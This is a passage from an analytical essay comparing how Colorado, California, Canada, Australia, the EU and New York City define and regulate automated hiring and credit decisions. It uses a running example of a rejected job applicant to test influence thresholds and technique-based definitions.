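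The act expressly preserves claims under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law and requires courts to divide fault between a developer and a deployer according to their share of responsibility. It also voids some contract terms that would shift liability for discrimination from one to the other. However, the applicant has to suspect discrimination and bring a claim, and the act gives her no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice, explanation and review duties, and until 2030 must usually first give a business 60 days to fix a violation.

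The change adds protection when a decision is made with a hand-written points card, which might well not have counted as AI under the 2024 act, but removes protection when it is made with a language model, which clearly did count. A functional definition did not require that loss. The legislature could have removed "infers" and kept the impact assessments, although they would then have applied to many more organisations and probably met more resistance.

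### California, Canada and Australia

Other governments have also defined their scope by the decision, with very different duties attached.

| Law or policy | Words that set its scope | Decisions covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2026 act | "uses computation to generate output" | Seven areas, including work, credit and public benefits | Notice, explanation, correction and human review |
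| California's employment rules | "a computational process that makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" | Hiring, promotion and other employment benefits | No discrimination, and record-keeping |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" | Federal administrative decisions | Impact assessment, with further duties set by risk |
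| Australia's Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | "a computer program" that makes a decision or does something closely related to making it | Decisions likely to significantly affect a person's rights or interests | Description in a privacy policy |

The employment rules of California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's civil rights regulations, took effect on 1 October 2025. Their definition of an automated-decision system covers systems that use AI, machine learning, algorithms, statistics or other data processing. The council's examples include computer-based tests of personality or aptitude and software that searches résumés for particular terms, which is simple to write without machine learning.

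These rules are part of California's employment discrimination law. They prohibit employers from using an automated-decision system that discriminates unlawfully and require them to keep the related records for four years. The rules don't directly require employers to test for bias, but evidence of testing, or the lack of it, can matter when an applicant brings a claim. Unlike Colorado's new act, this gives employers a reason to look for the kind of pattern that Ruth can't see.

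California also excludes spreadsheet software, as long as it doesn't make a decision about an employment benefit. This condition doesn't depend on technique, so the exclusion may cover a spreadsheet that only helps a manager decide, whether its points were written by hand or learned from data. The gap matters less than Colorado's, because discrimination law applies to an employer's hiring decisions whether or not the spreadsheet counts as an automated-decision system.

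Canada's directive binds federal departments, not private employers or lenders. It defines the systems it covers by whether they help or replace a human decision-maker, and lists techniques such as rules-based systems, regression and machine learning only as examples. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by showing that officials wrote every rule in its system.

Before using such a system, the department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It awards points for risk, takes some account of safeguards, and assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. One risk question is whether the algorithm would be hard to interpret or explain, so an opaque model can score higher than a readable set of rules used for the same purpose. Canada thus applies the banks' argument about transparency when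 setting duties, so a readable scorecard can face lighter duties but remains within the directive's scope.

Australia's new duty comes from a 2024 amendment to its Privacy Act. Any program can qualify, and the government's explanatory memorandum for the bill mentioned pre-programmed rules as well as machine learning. But the program must use personal information, and the decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly, such as refusing a statutory benefit or access to an important service.

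The duty is slight, requiring an organisation only to state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or substantially support. A rejected person gets no individual notice, explanation or review under this provision. Most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act.

Canada's directive combines a wide scope with substantial duties, though Colorado and Australia might suggest that a wide scope is practical only if the duties are light. Canada is an imperfect counterexample, because a government can impose rules on its own departments that it would struggle to impose on every shop and landlord.

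### The overbreadth objection

Business groups argue that Colorado's act covers too much ordinary software. In July 2026, CCIA, a technology trade association, warned that the act's broad language could "disrupt routine commercial and employment operations" and leave companies with different obligations in different states (CCIA, 2026).

The US Chamber of Commerce, a federation that represents more than three million businesses, made the most specific version of this objection in its September submission on the Colorado attorney general's proposed rules. *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) argued that the rules could cover scheduling, attendance monitoring and other everyday management tools, and that small businesses might give up useful AI tools or leave Colorado because they couldn't afford to comply.

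The Chamber asked the state to list technologies that normally wouldn't materially influence a consequential decision, such as "deterministic systems implementing predefined human criteria" and "threshold-based eligibility checks". In October it went further in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), asking the state to confirm that tools with pre-set "if-then" cut-offs aren't covered ADMT at all, because they "exercise no discretion of their own".

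The objection has some force. For example, a program might compare each benefit applicant's income with a limit set by statute. If the income figure is right, a human reviewer has no power to reach a different result. Telling the applicant that the agency used automated decision-making technology may add little to telling her that she earns too much. Millions of routine checks work like this, and sending a notice for each one costs money.

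But the argument from discretion supports coverage at least as well as exclusion. Managers exercised discretion when they chose 30 points as the cut-off, and the software applies that cut-off to every applicant, with nobody there to notice that Ruth's case is unusual. The less discretion a tool leaves, the more its output determines what happens to her. An eligibility check that blocks an application affects eligibility, whether or not it involves judgment.

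Even the income check can use the wrong figure, such as last year's income or somebody else's. The applicant needs to know which figure the program used and how to correct it, whether the program contains one rule or a neural network.

The text of the act also counts against the Chamber's position. It lists "constraining, ranking, scoring" among the ways an output can affect a decision, and a hard cut-off constrains a decision. The legislature also considered tools that don't learn, and excluded some spreadsheets, but only if they require human analysis. That condition would be almost unnecessary if every deterministic tool with human criteria were already outside the definition. The attorney general may clarify what "materially influence" means, but a rule exempting all if-then rejections would come close to rewriting the definition.

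The word "deterministic" would also fail to separate simple tools from complex ones, because boosted trees are complex but deterministic. A developer can also run a language model with random word choice turned off, give it a rubric written by managers, and describe the result as a system that implements predefined human criteria. The Chamber might reply that the model's weights are not human criteria, but then the boundary would depend on who or what set the weights, and fitted scorecards would again be in dispute.

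As the Chamber points out, Colorado's definitions are broader than those in California's privacy rules and the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, but mainly because those laws cover only more heavily automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and California's privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An if-then rule that rejects people without human review fits both descriptions. These laws therefore support the Chamber's case for a higher influence threshold, but not its case for exempting deterministic tools.

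Much of the cost that worries businesses comes from particular duties, which the state can adjust without changing the law's scope. The Chamber objects to naming every source of personal data and to holding back an adverse decision during a review. Some duties cost less when the system is simple. Developers must describe the categories of data used to train a covered system, so a developer that used no training data has nothing to describe. According to Crenshaw, a deployer that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would not comply with the August draft. A business that uses a points card can give those reasons by reading out the card, while one that uses a language model may struggle.

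O'Shaughnessy's advice to start broad and narrow later suits this dispute. Colorado could exempt the checks that cause the most pointless paperwork, such as comparisons with a limit set by law, while keeping the right to correct data. An exemption for all predefined criteria would also cover the managers' card, which they may have based on a hunch.

### The unfinished rules and the xAI lawsuit

The act requires the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first formal proposal to 11 August 2026. An interim draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

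Technology, banking and other business groups complained at the hearing about possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy organisation EPIC, together with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called for stronger rules.

The interim draft gave businesses part of what they wanted. As Crenshaw describes it, a business could use consistently applied hard cut-offs as evidence that an output didn't materially influence a decision. The Chamber was still asking for a full exemption for if-then tools, so the draft evidently didn't include one. The draft would also let rejected applicants get their final score or rank on request. The Chamber opposes this because a disclosed score might help someone reverse-engineer the model. In a cover letter,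 Weiser's department promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

Enforcement may not begin in January anyway. On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the language model Grok, sued Weiser in federal court over the 2024 act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises xAI's six constitutional claims, which include violations of free speech and equal protection. xAI objected especially that the act counted differential treatment as discrimination but exempted treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The US government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April.

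Three days later, with Weiser's agreement, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement. The order also covers any replacement the legislature enacted in the same session, which includes the 2026 act. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law, within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. Weiser can't investigate or penalise violations that happen up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

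As worded, the pause isn't limited to xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) likewise described it as halting enforcement of the whole law. If Colorado adopts its rules on 31 December, xAI could file as late as 28 January, and the court would then need time to decide. A retailer that ignored the act throughout that period would break the law, but under the order as it stands, the attorney general could never penalize it for doing so.

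The replacement act removed much of what xAI challenged, including the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exemption for diversity measures. The judge allowed for this by letting xAI amend its complaint if necessary. By mid-November, the court's record showed no amended complaint or request for an injunction. The deadline for requesting an injunction won't start to run until the rules are final.

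## How much a score must influence the decision

Suppose the retail chain stops rejecting people automatically. The software still scores Ruth below the cut-off, but a manager now opens her application, sees the score and decides whether to interview her. The formula and the job are the same, and the manager may well reject her too. Whether the chain owes her a notice or an explanation now depends on the influence threshold, which is how much an output must shape a decision before a law applies.

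Employers can therefore avoid function-based laws too, without changing their software, by putting a person between the score and the decision. This works equally well for a language model and a points card. Removing the threshold would cause a different problem, because the whole law would then apply even if a recruiter saw a score and ignored it.

| Law | Words that set the threshold | How the chain might fall outside |
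|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | A manager with real power over the result makes the decision |
| California's privacy rules | "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making | A manager understands the score, weighs it with other information and can change the decision |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | Another criterion counts for at least as much as the score, and the score never overrules other conclusions |
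| Colorado's 2026 act | "materially influence" | The score is a minor factor or doesn't affect the outcome |

By their wording, these run from narrow to wide. In practice the order is less tidy, mainly because of a German credit score.

### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

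Having a person take part doesn't by itself release an employer from the rule on decisions made "solely" by computer, according to guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018. Routinely applying the computer's result without any actual influence on it doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet future payments and supplies it to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had sent it information about her. She asked SCHUFA for an explanation and for the deletion of data she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued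 that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

The court held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the referring German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not be the decision-maker, or from the bank, which didn't know the formula.

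The ruling didn't depend on how SCHUFA computed the score. The court described the method only as mathematical and statistical, so the European dispute over whether logistic regression "infers" has no bearing on Article 22.

A vendor that scores Ruth for the retail chain is in a similar position to SCHUFA if managers nearly always reject applicants with low scores. The position is less clear when the chain calculates the score itself. No second company holds the formula, so the gap that concerned the court doesn't arise, and a judge might ask only whether the manager really made the decision. The court also set no figure for "strongly". Refusal in almost all cases was enough, but a lender that approves a third of its low scorers can't tell from the judgment whether it relies on scores strongly enough for the rule to apply.

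### California's three-part test

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must understand the output well enough to use it, consider it together with whatever else is relevant to the case, and be free to reach a different result.

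A manager who clicks "confirm" on a list of rejections fails this test, but one who reads Ruth's application, understands what a 25 means and has the power to interview her anyway passes it, even if she agrees with the software every time. California's test concerns how the person works, whereas what mattered in SCHUFA was how often the result followed the score. A bank whose staff study every file and still refuse nearly everyone with a poor score could therefore be outside California's rules but inside Article 22.

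A business that passes the test does not have to give notice before using the system, explain on request how the system produced its output, or offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Even when the rules apply, employers do not have to offer the opt-out or appeal if they use the system solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

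### New York City's double definition

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since 5 July 2023, combines a technique test with an influence threshold. It covers computer processes "derived from" machine learning, statistical modelling, "data analytics" or AI, if they produce a simplified output such as a score or recommendation. The law applies only if the employer uses that output to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making when screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion.

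An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people, or gives them high scores, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

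"Data analytics" could describe almost any program, so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed the technique test in its rules. The tool must generate a prediction or a classification, and a computer must "at least in part" identify the inputs, their relative importance and, if applicable, other parameters, to improve accuracy. An earlier draft also required the developer to refine the model with cross-validation or with separate training and test data. The department dropped that requirement, which would have exempted carelessly fitted models.

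The managers' points card is outside this definition because people chose both the questions and the points. The employer can use it to reject thousands of applicants without having to get it audited.

The department's rules then list three ways in which a score can substantially assist or replace discretion:

- the employer relies on the score alone
- the employer uses it as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other
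- the employer uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment

Suppose the chain bases hiring on an interview weighted at 40%, a boosted-tree score at 35% and references at 25%. The score doesn't have the largest weight, so the chain needs no audit as long as it doesn't use the score to overrule other conclusions. Raising the score to 40% and cutting references to 20% wouldn't change this, because the score still wouldn't count for more than the interview.

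Stated weights can also be misleading. An interview might count for 40% of a candidate's total and the score for 35%. If every candidate gets a 7 or an 8 out of 10 in the interview while the scores range from 2 to 10, the interview can separate two candidates by at most 0.4 points in the total, while the score can separate them by up to 2.8. The score would then decide most of the hires despite its smaller official weight. Many managers don't use numerical weights at all, so an employer may have little evidence beyond its own impression of what mattered most.

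The chain would have more trouble arguing this if it used the score to choose whom to interview, because there would be no interview yet to outweigh the score. It would need to say that managers also read the applications and give their own impressions at least as much weight as the score.

The chain could still face a discrimination claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that applicants can challenge the adverse impact of managers' subjective judgments as well as of scored tests. But an applicant bringing that claim would have no published audit to start from.

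### Why so few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

Wright and colleagues don't conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law, because an employer that thinks it is outside the definition doesn't have to publish anything or tell the city why. The students therefore couldn't distinguish an employer that used no scoring tool from one that used a tool illegally, a problem they called "null compliance".

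An employer with a scoring tool and no audit might have decided that no computer chose the tool's inputs or weights, or that its recruiters gave something else at least as much weight as the score. It might also never have heard of the law. Its careers page would look the same in each case, so the study can't show how many employers the technique test and the influence threshold each exclude, or which excludes more.

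Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios between different groups' rates above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. The tools may have treated groups similarly. But employers decide for themselves whether the definition covers them, and an employer with an unfavorable result has a reason to reconsider whether the definition covers it. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to scoring tools in general.

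Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law left key terms unclear, including which tools it covers, so that auditors, vendors and employers had to work out for themselves what it meant in practice. Sixteen interviews can't establish how often employers used each argument, but they make it more plausible that scope was a real problem and not just an excuse that researchers imagined.

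The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined how New York City had enforced the law. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied largely on complaints and had received only two. Staff at 311, the city's helpline, misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

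These figures suggest that weak enforcement is a good part of the explanation, but the violations are only potential ones. To establish a violation, the city would have to learn how each company's tool was built and how its recruiters used the output, and it can't learn either from a website. The city could make this much easier by requiring any employer that uses a scored tool to keep a short record of which part of the definition the tool doesn't meet and why.

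### Colorado's two standards

Colorado's act has no general requirement that a computer learn anything, so its scope depends more on the influence threshold. An output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trifling one, and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) called this threshold significantly lower than California's. The trade group wanted a presumption that general-purpose AI tools don't trigger the act as long as a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output.

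In its August 2026 *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, the Colorado Department of Law offered two readings of the phrase and asked the public to comment on them.

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It isn't de minimis merely because something else mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not "a substantial factor", and it may be de minimis if other factors, independent of the output, played a significantly larger role.

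If a manager bases a fifth of her decision on Ruth's score and the rest on an interview, the chain is covered under Standard 1 but may well not be covered under Standard 2. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, likewise expected that businesses could more easily argue under Standard 2 that the act did not cover them. Standard 2 is a strained reading of the statute, since few people would call a fifth of a hiring decision trivial.

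Both standards use the same presumption. The department would presume material influence if three things are true:

- the output concerns the individual
- the decision-maker reviews it before or while deciding, or somebody uses it to screen what the decision-maker sees
- the decision is consistent with it

So if the manager sees Ruth's low score and rejects her, the chain has to produce evidence that the score didn't matter.

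That evidence also differs between the two standards. Under Standard 1, the chain could show that the manager recorded a judgment before seeing the score, never looked at it, or decided against it. It could also show that she relied on "other previously documented and consistently applied dispositive factors", such as a minimum grade average. Under Standard 2, the relevant evidence is that she independently reviewed substantial other information consistent with the outcome, and had the understanding and authority to decide on that basis.

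The cut-off rebuttal makes sense in its simplest form. A college might use software to rank applicants but also have a published rule that nobody with a grade average below 3.0 gets in. An applicant with a 2.7 would have been rejected however the software ranked them, so the ranking didn't affect the outcome.

The retail chain could use this to avoid explaining a language model's rating. Managers could write a rule that nobody who has left two jobs within three months gets an interview, and apply it to everyone. Ruth fails this rule, so the chain can say that the model's rating of her paragraph about the angry customer made no difference. That may be true, but then a hand-written rule has decided her application, and it may be no better founded than the rating.

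The word "other" means that the factor has to be something other than the output of the automated system. That condition is easy to meet if a clerk compares the grade with 3.0, but if a program does it and returns "ineligible", the result itself looks like an output that sets a threshold and settles the outcome. The better reading is that a cut-off can show that a separate ranking didn't matter, but can't remove the program that applies it from the act's scope. This is also why a mere rebuttal didn't satisfy the US Chamber of Commerce.

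### Which standard Colorado chose

According to Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, the interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2. The draft kept the rebuttal for hard cut-offs, which had appeared only in Standard 1 in August.

A final version seems to exist. The recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. If so, xAI's 28 days to ask for an injunction would end on 17 December.

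The adopted text keeps the presumption, which, as Staney quotes it, applies to a score or ranking that the deployer reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut it, an employer needs evidence of what other information the recruiter had, how much time they had, and whether they could overrule the score. That is much closer to Standard 2 than to Standard 1, and Standard 2 was already in the October draft, so Colorado probably adopted Standard 2.

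Business groups had mostly pushed in this direction. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, supported a strengthened form of Standard 2. It also asked the state to recognise that software doesn't materially influence a decision when it only selects cases for human review. That is reasonable if everyone the software selects gets a full review, but much less so if the reviewer knows that the software selects the doubtful cases.

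The Chamber still objected to the presumption in the October draft. Crenshaw argued that treating agreement with an output as a sign of influence "conflates correlation with causation", because a trained reviewer can reach the same result independently. Crenshaw is right that agreement alone can't show whether the manager followed the score or would have rejected Ruth anyway. But only the employer has any evidence on the question, so it seems fair to make the employer produce it.

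CCIA suggested a more direct indicator: whether removing the output would leave the result unchanged "in the substantial majority of cases". Comparing results with and without the output is the right test, but it should not depend on what happens in most cases. If 100 of 1,000 applicants lose an interview because of a score, the result is still unchanged for 90% of them.

Consumer groups objected for the opposite reason. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Part of the August draft, as Byte Back describes it, supports her. If an applicant complains about a rejection, the person who reviews it must be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, be shielded from pressure by managers, and do the review without automated decision-making technology. But a person's involvement in the original decision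 can take the employer out of the act, leaving the applicant with no right to that review, and this person can look at the score and needs no such independence.

### Do people depart from the score?

California's test and Colorado's Standard 2 both rest on the assumption that a competent person with other information and the authority to disagree will exercise some judgment of their own, but the evidence for it is not encouraging.

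In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. The candidates' names and affiliations signalled their race, and the researchers controlled the quality of the résumés. Participants who had no AI help, or recommendations without a racial preference, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

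The recommendations changed what the participants chose, even though the participants had the résumés in front of them and were free to choose someone else. An employer could cite that access and freedom to argue that its recruiters decided independently. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, since the participants were recruited online, had no stake in the hire and were often choosing between equally good candidates, where a recommendation is an easy way to break the tie. A recruiter might resist more when a strong applicant gets a bad score.

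Professional recruiters can also rely too heavily on AI. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 résumés with AI recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, were more likely to simply accept its choice, and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. If this holds more widely, human review will weaken as scoring tools improve, even though the paperwork describing it stays the same.

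Real workplaces add pressure from above, which helps explain why the managers in Autor and Scarborough's study so rarely hired "red" applicants.

Managers sometimes overrule scores, and their choices can turn out worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied job tests at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. So a law that rewarded employers for overruling their scores could make hiring worse without making it fairer. Whether a law applies should depend on how much the score changes decisions, not on whether it improves them.

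An employer could measure the score's influence with a small version of Wilson and colleagues' experiment, hiding the score from managers for a random sample of applications and comparing rejection rates for low scorers. If managers reject 80% of low scorers when they can see the score and 50% when they can't, about three in ten low scorers are losing an interview because of the score. Standard 1's rebuttal for judgments that a manager recorded before seeing the output approximates this comparison. Under California's test, an employer can show human involvement without such a comparison.

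## The same decisions from different code

If no manager reviews the results, the chain meets every influence threshold, because the score alone determines the outcome. All four versions of its software reject Ruth, so any difference in coverage must come from technique. The table below assumes that the chain hires in all three places and doesn't keep its scores in a spreadsheet.

| Version | EU AI Act | New York City's Local Law 144 | Colorado's 2026 act |
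|---|---|---|---|
| A: managers' points | Not covered: "rules defined solely by natural persons" | Not covered: no computer "at least in part" chose the inputs or weights | Covered: "uses computation to generate output" |
| B: fitted points card | Unclear: regression may be only "basic data processing" | Probably covered: "derived from" statistical modelling | Covered: same phrase |
| C: boosted trees | Covered: "learn from data how to achieve certain objectives" | Covered: a computer "at least in part" chose the inputs and weights | Covered: same phrase |
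| D: language model with a rubric | Covered: same phrase as C | Probably covered: "derived from" machine learning | Covered: same phrase |

In version B, managers chose the four questions and a computer set only the weights. New York's rule mentions inputs and their importance together, so an employer could argue that the computer has to choose both, though the phrase "at least in part" makes that argument weak. In version D, the employer could point out that the rule requires the computer to set the weights to make the prediction or classification more accurate, whereas the developer trained the model to predict text, not to rate shop workers. The European Commission is clearer, because its examples of machine learning include language models that learn to predict the next token, a word or part of one (paragraph 36).

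A better definition of AI wouldn't remove the split. In *How VADER is your AI*, Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) collected examples of AI, of other computing and of work from other fields, and checked whether legal definitions from the US, the UK, the EU and Brazil sorted them correctly. None did well enough to be appropriate for regulation. But even a definition that passed their test would cover version C and leave out version A, though Ruth would have lost the job under either version.

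### Turning a learned model into a points card

Suppose the chain wants to replace version C's trees with a short card that rejects nearly the same people. A computer runs old applications through version C and fits a card to the resulting decisions instead of to who stayed in the job. Training a simpler model to imitate a more complex one is called distillation.

The distilled card may look like the managers' card, but how it was built still matters in the EU. The European Commission treats building and use as two phases of a system's life, and an element of the definition need not be present in both (10). It describes basic data processing as involving no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle" (46), and a distilled card doesn't fit that description. New York's definition probably covers the card too, since a computer set the points. Colorado's covers it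 however the points were set.

If a card with four questions copies version C and predicts as well as its hundreds of trees, the chain could argue that version C also falls outside the Act under paragraph 49, which excludes systems that a basic statistical method could match. The wording allows this argument, but a court would probably reject it because the exclusion seems meant for averages.

Enforcement is the bigger problem, because an inspector can't tell from the card alone whether a computer calculated the points or people chose them in a meeting. The inspector would need the chain's records of how it built the card, if it kept any.

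### How closely simple scores match complex ones

The retail example already includes one nearly perfect copy. An applicant with at most two abandoned jobs can answer the four questions in 90 different ways, and version B's rounded card gives the same decision as the regression behind it for all 90. The managers' card from version A agrees with them on 76. (These are combinations of answers, not applicants, and some combinations would be much more common than others.)

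*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), the best-known real comparison, examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Using records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, it found that COMPAS predicted correctly in 65.4% of cases, and a logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions did so in 66.8%. Dressel and Farid wrote that COMPAS may use up to 137 pieces of information, but its maker replied that the risk score uses only six, so the difference in complexity may have been smaller than it looked.

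Others have got similar results with even simpler formats. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2018), Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues used a computer to search the Broward County data for the best short list of if-then rules. It found three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that were about as accurate as COMPAS. Jung and colleagues, who devised the method behind version B's card, found that such cards performed about as well as much more complex models across 22 datasets.

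But two equally accurate tools can make different decisions. Two tools that are each right about 65% of people would disagree about 70% of them if they never made the same mistake. Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured this kind of disagreement in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). On the COMPAS data, a model that was 1% less accurate than the best one could give conflicting predictions for more than 17% of people. A firm that swaps one accurate model for another may therefore reject quite different applicants. Distillation reduces this problem because it fits the simple model to the old model's decisions.

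These studies used short lists of facts, such as age and convictions. Ruth's paragraph about the angry customer is harder to turn into points, though not impossible. In *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (2023), Singh, Askari and colleagues used a language model to work out a fixed score for each word or short phrase, then discarded the model. The resulting program classifies a text by adding up the scores of its phrases. On some tasks it beat GPT-J, a language model with 10,000 times as many parameters. But GPT-J is weak by current standards, and adding up phrase scores is better suited to telling whether a film review is positive than whether Ruth solved a problem.

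### A manager adopts a language model's rules

Suppose a manager asks a language model for a points card for hiring shop staff. The model produces the same points as version A, and the manager approves them unchanged. The software that scores applicants only adds and subtracts.

It is hard to say that natural persons "solely" defined these rules. The manager might reply that approving the rules counts as defining them, just as a legislature makes a law even if a clerk drafted it. That would be a good argument if the text said only "defined by natural persons", but it makes the word "solely" nearly redundant.

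Even if the card doesn't qualify for the exclusion, it is an AI system only if it infers how to generate outputs, and the Commission looks for AI techniques used in building it (30). The chain could argue that the language model is a separate system that helped to write the card, as a word processor might have done. A regulator could respond that the model chose every weight, which is the most important step in building a scoring system.

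Programmers often use language models to write code, and a very broad reading would go too far if it treated a payroll program as AI just because a language model wrote its code. A workable distinction is whether the language model determined what the rules reward and by how much, or only wrote code for choices that people had already made. The Act's text doesn't make this distinction, so the card's status is unclear.

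New York's rule has a similar gap. A computer suggested the relative importance of each answer, but nobody measured whether the suggestion improved accuracy, so an employer could argue that the rule doesn't cover the card. The US federal exclusion for "only" human-defined rules raises the same doubt as the EU's "solely". Colorado's law covers the card regardless of who wrote it.

### Rules filter first, then a language model ranks

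Many employers would combine techniques. Suppose 1,000 people apply, a hand-written rule about weekend availability removes 800, and a language model ranks the other 200. The employer interviews the top 20. The rule rejects 800 of the 980 people who get no interview, and the language model never processes those 800 applications.

Whether the EU's AI Act protects those 800 depends on whether the filter and the ranking are one system. If a vendor sells them as one product, the whole product is probably an AI system, but a filter that the chain runs as a separate program probably isn't. The European Commission says to look at the "specific architecture and functionality of a given system" (61), but doesn't explain where one system ends and the next begins.

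In New York, the order of the steps can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and the filter lets through 50 women and 150 men. The language model then selects 10% of each group, or 5 women and 15 men. An auditor who examines only the ranking finds identical selection rates, even though 1% of the female applicants and 3% of the male applicants get an interview.

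Colorado's act covers both steps, though a business might claim that the filter is excluded. The act excludes narrow data-processing functions that "do not generate a prediction or inference about a consumer or materially influence" a consequential decision, and a filter makes no prediction. In ordinary English, however, the exclusion applies only to functions that do neither, and a filter that rejects 800 people clearly influences decisions.

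### One changed cell in a spreadsheet

In the last conversion, a manager keeps applicants in a spreadsheet with one row each, and a formula in the last column adds up each applicant's points. The manager then replaces the formula with a function that sends the row to a language model and returns a score out of 100. The column still shows a number, and the manager still interviews the highest-scoring applicants.

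Adding the new function takes a minute, and an applicant has no way to notice the change. The European Commission treats spreadsheets as basic data processing only if they don't "incorporate AI enabled functionalities" (46), so the function probably makes the file part of an AI system. It also disqualifies the file from Colorado's spreadsheet exclusion, and New York's definition probably applies as well.

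The manager can also try to avoid the duties by copying the scores and pasting them back as plain numbers, which leaves a file with no AI function. This should not remove the duties, because the language model still produced every score. Regulators should therefore trace a score from its source to the decision and give little weight to the file that contains it.

### The argument that firms will avoid the law

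These conversions support a common argument against technique-based definitions:

1. Equal decisions carry equal stakes for the people they affect.
2. Duties that depend on technique cost money.
3. Firms can switch to a technique without those duties and keep making much the same decisions.
4. So some firms will switch.

The first premise explains why switching would matter, and the other two explain why it would happen. The first is true about the outcome, because Ruth loses the same interview whether a decision tree or a manager's formula rejects her. Her chance of being rejected by mistake, or of finding out why she was rejected, may still differ between techniques. Such differences can justify different duties for different techniques, but not exempting a technique from all duties.

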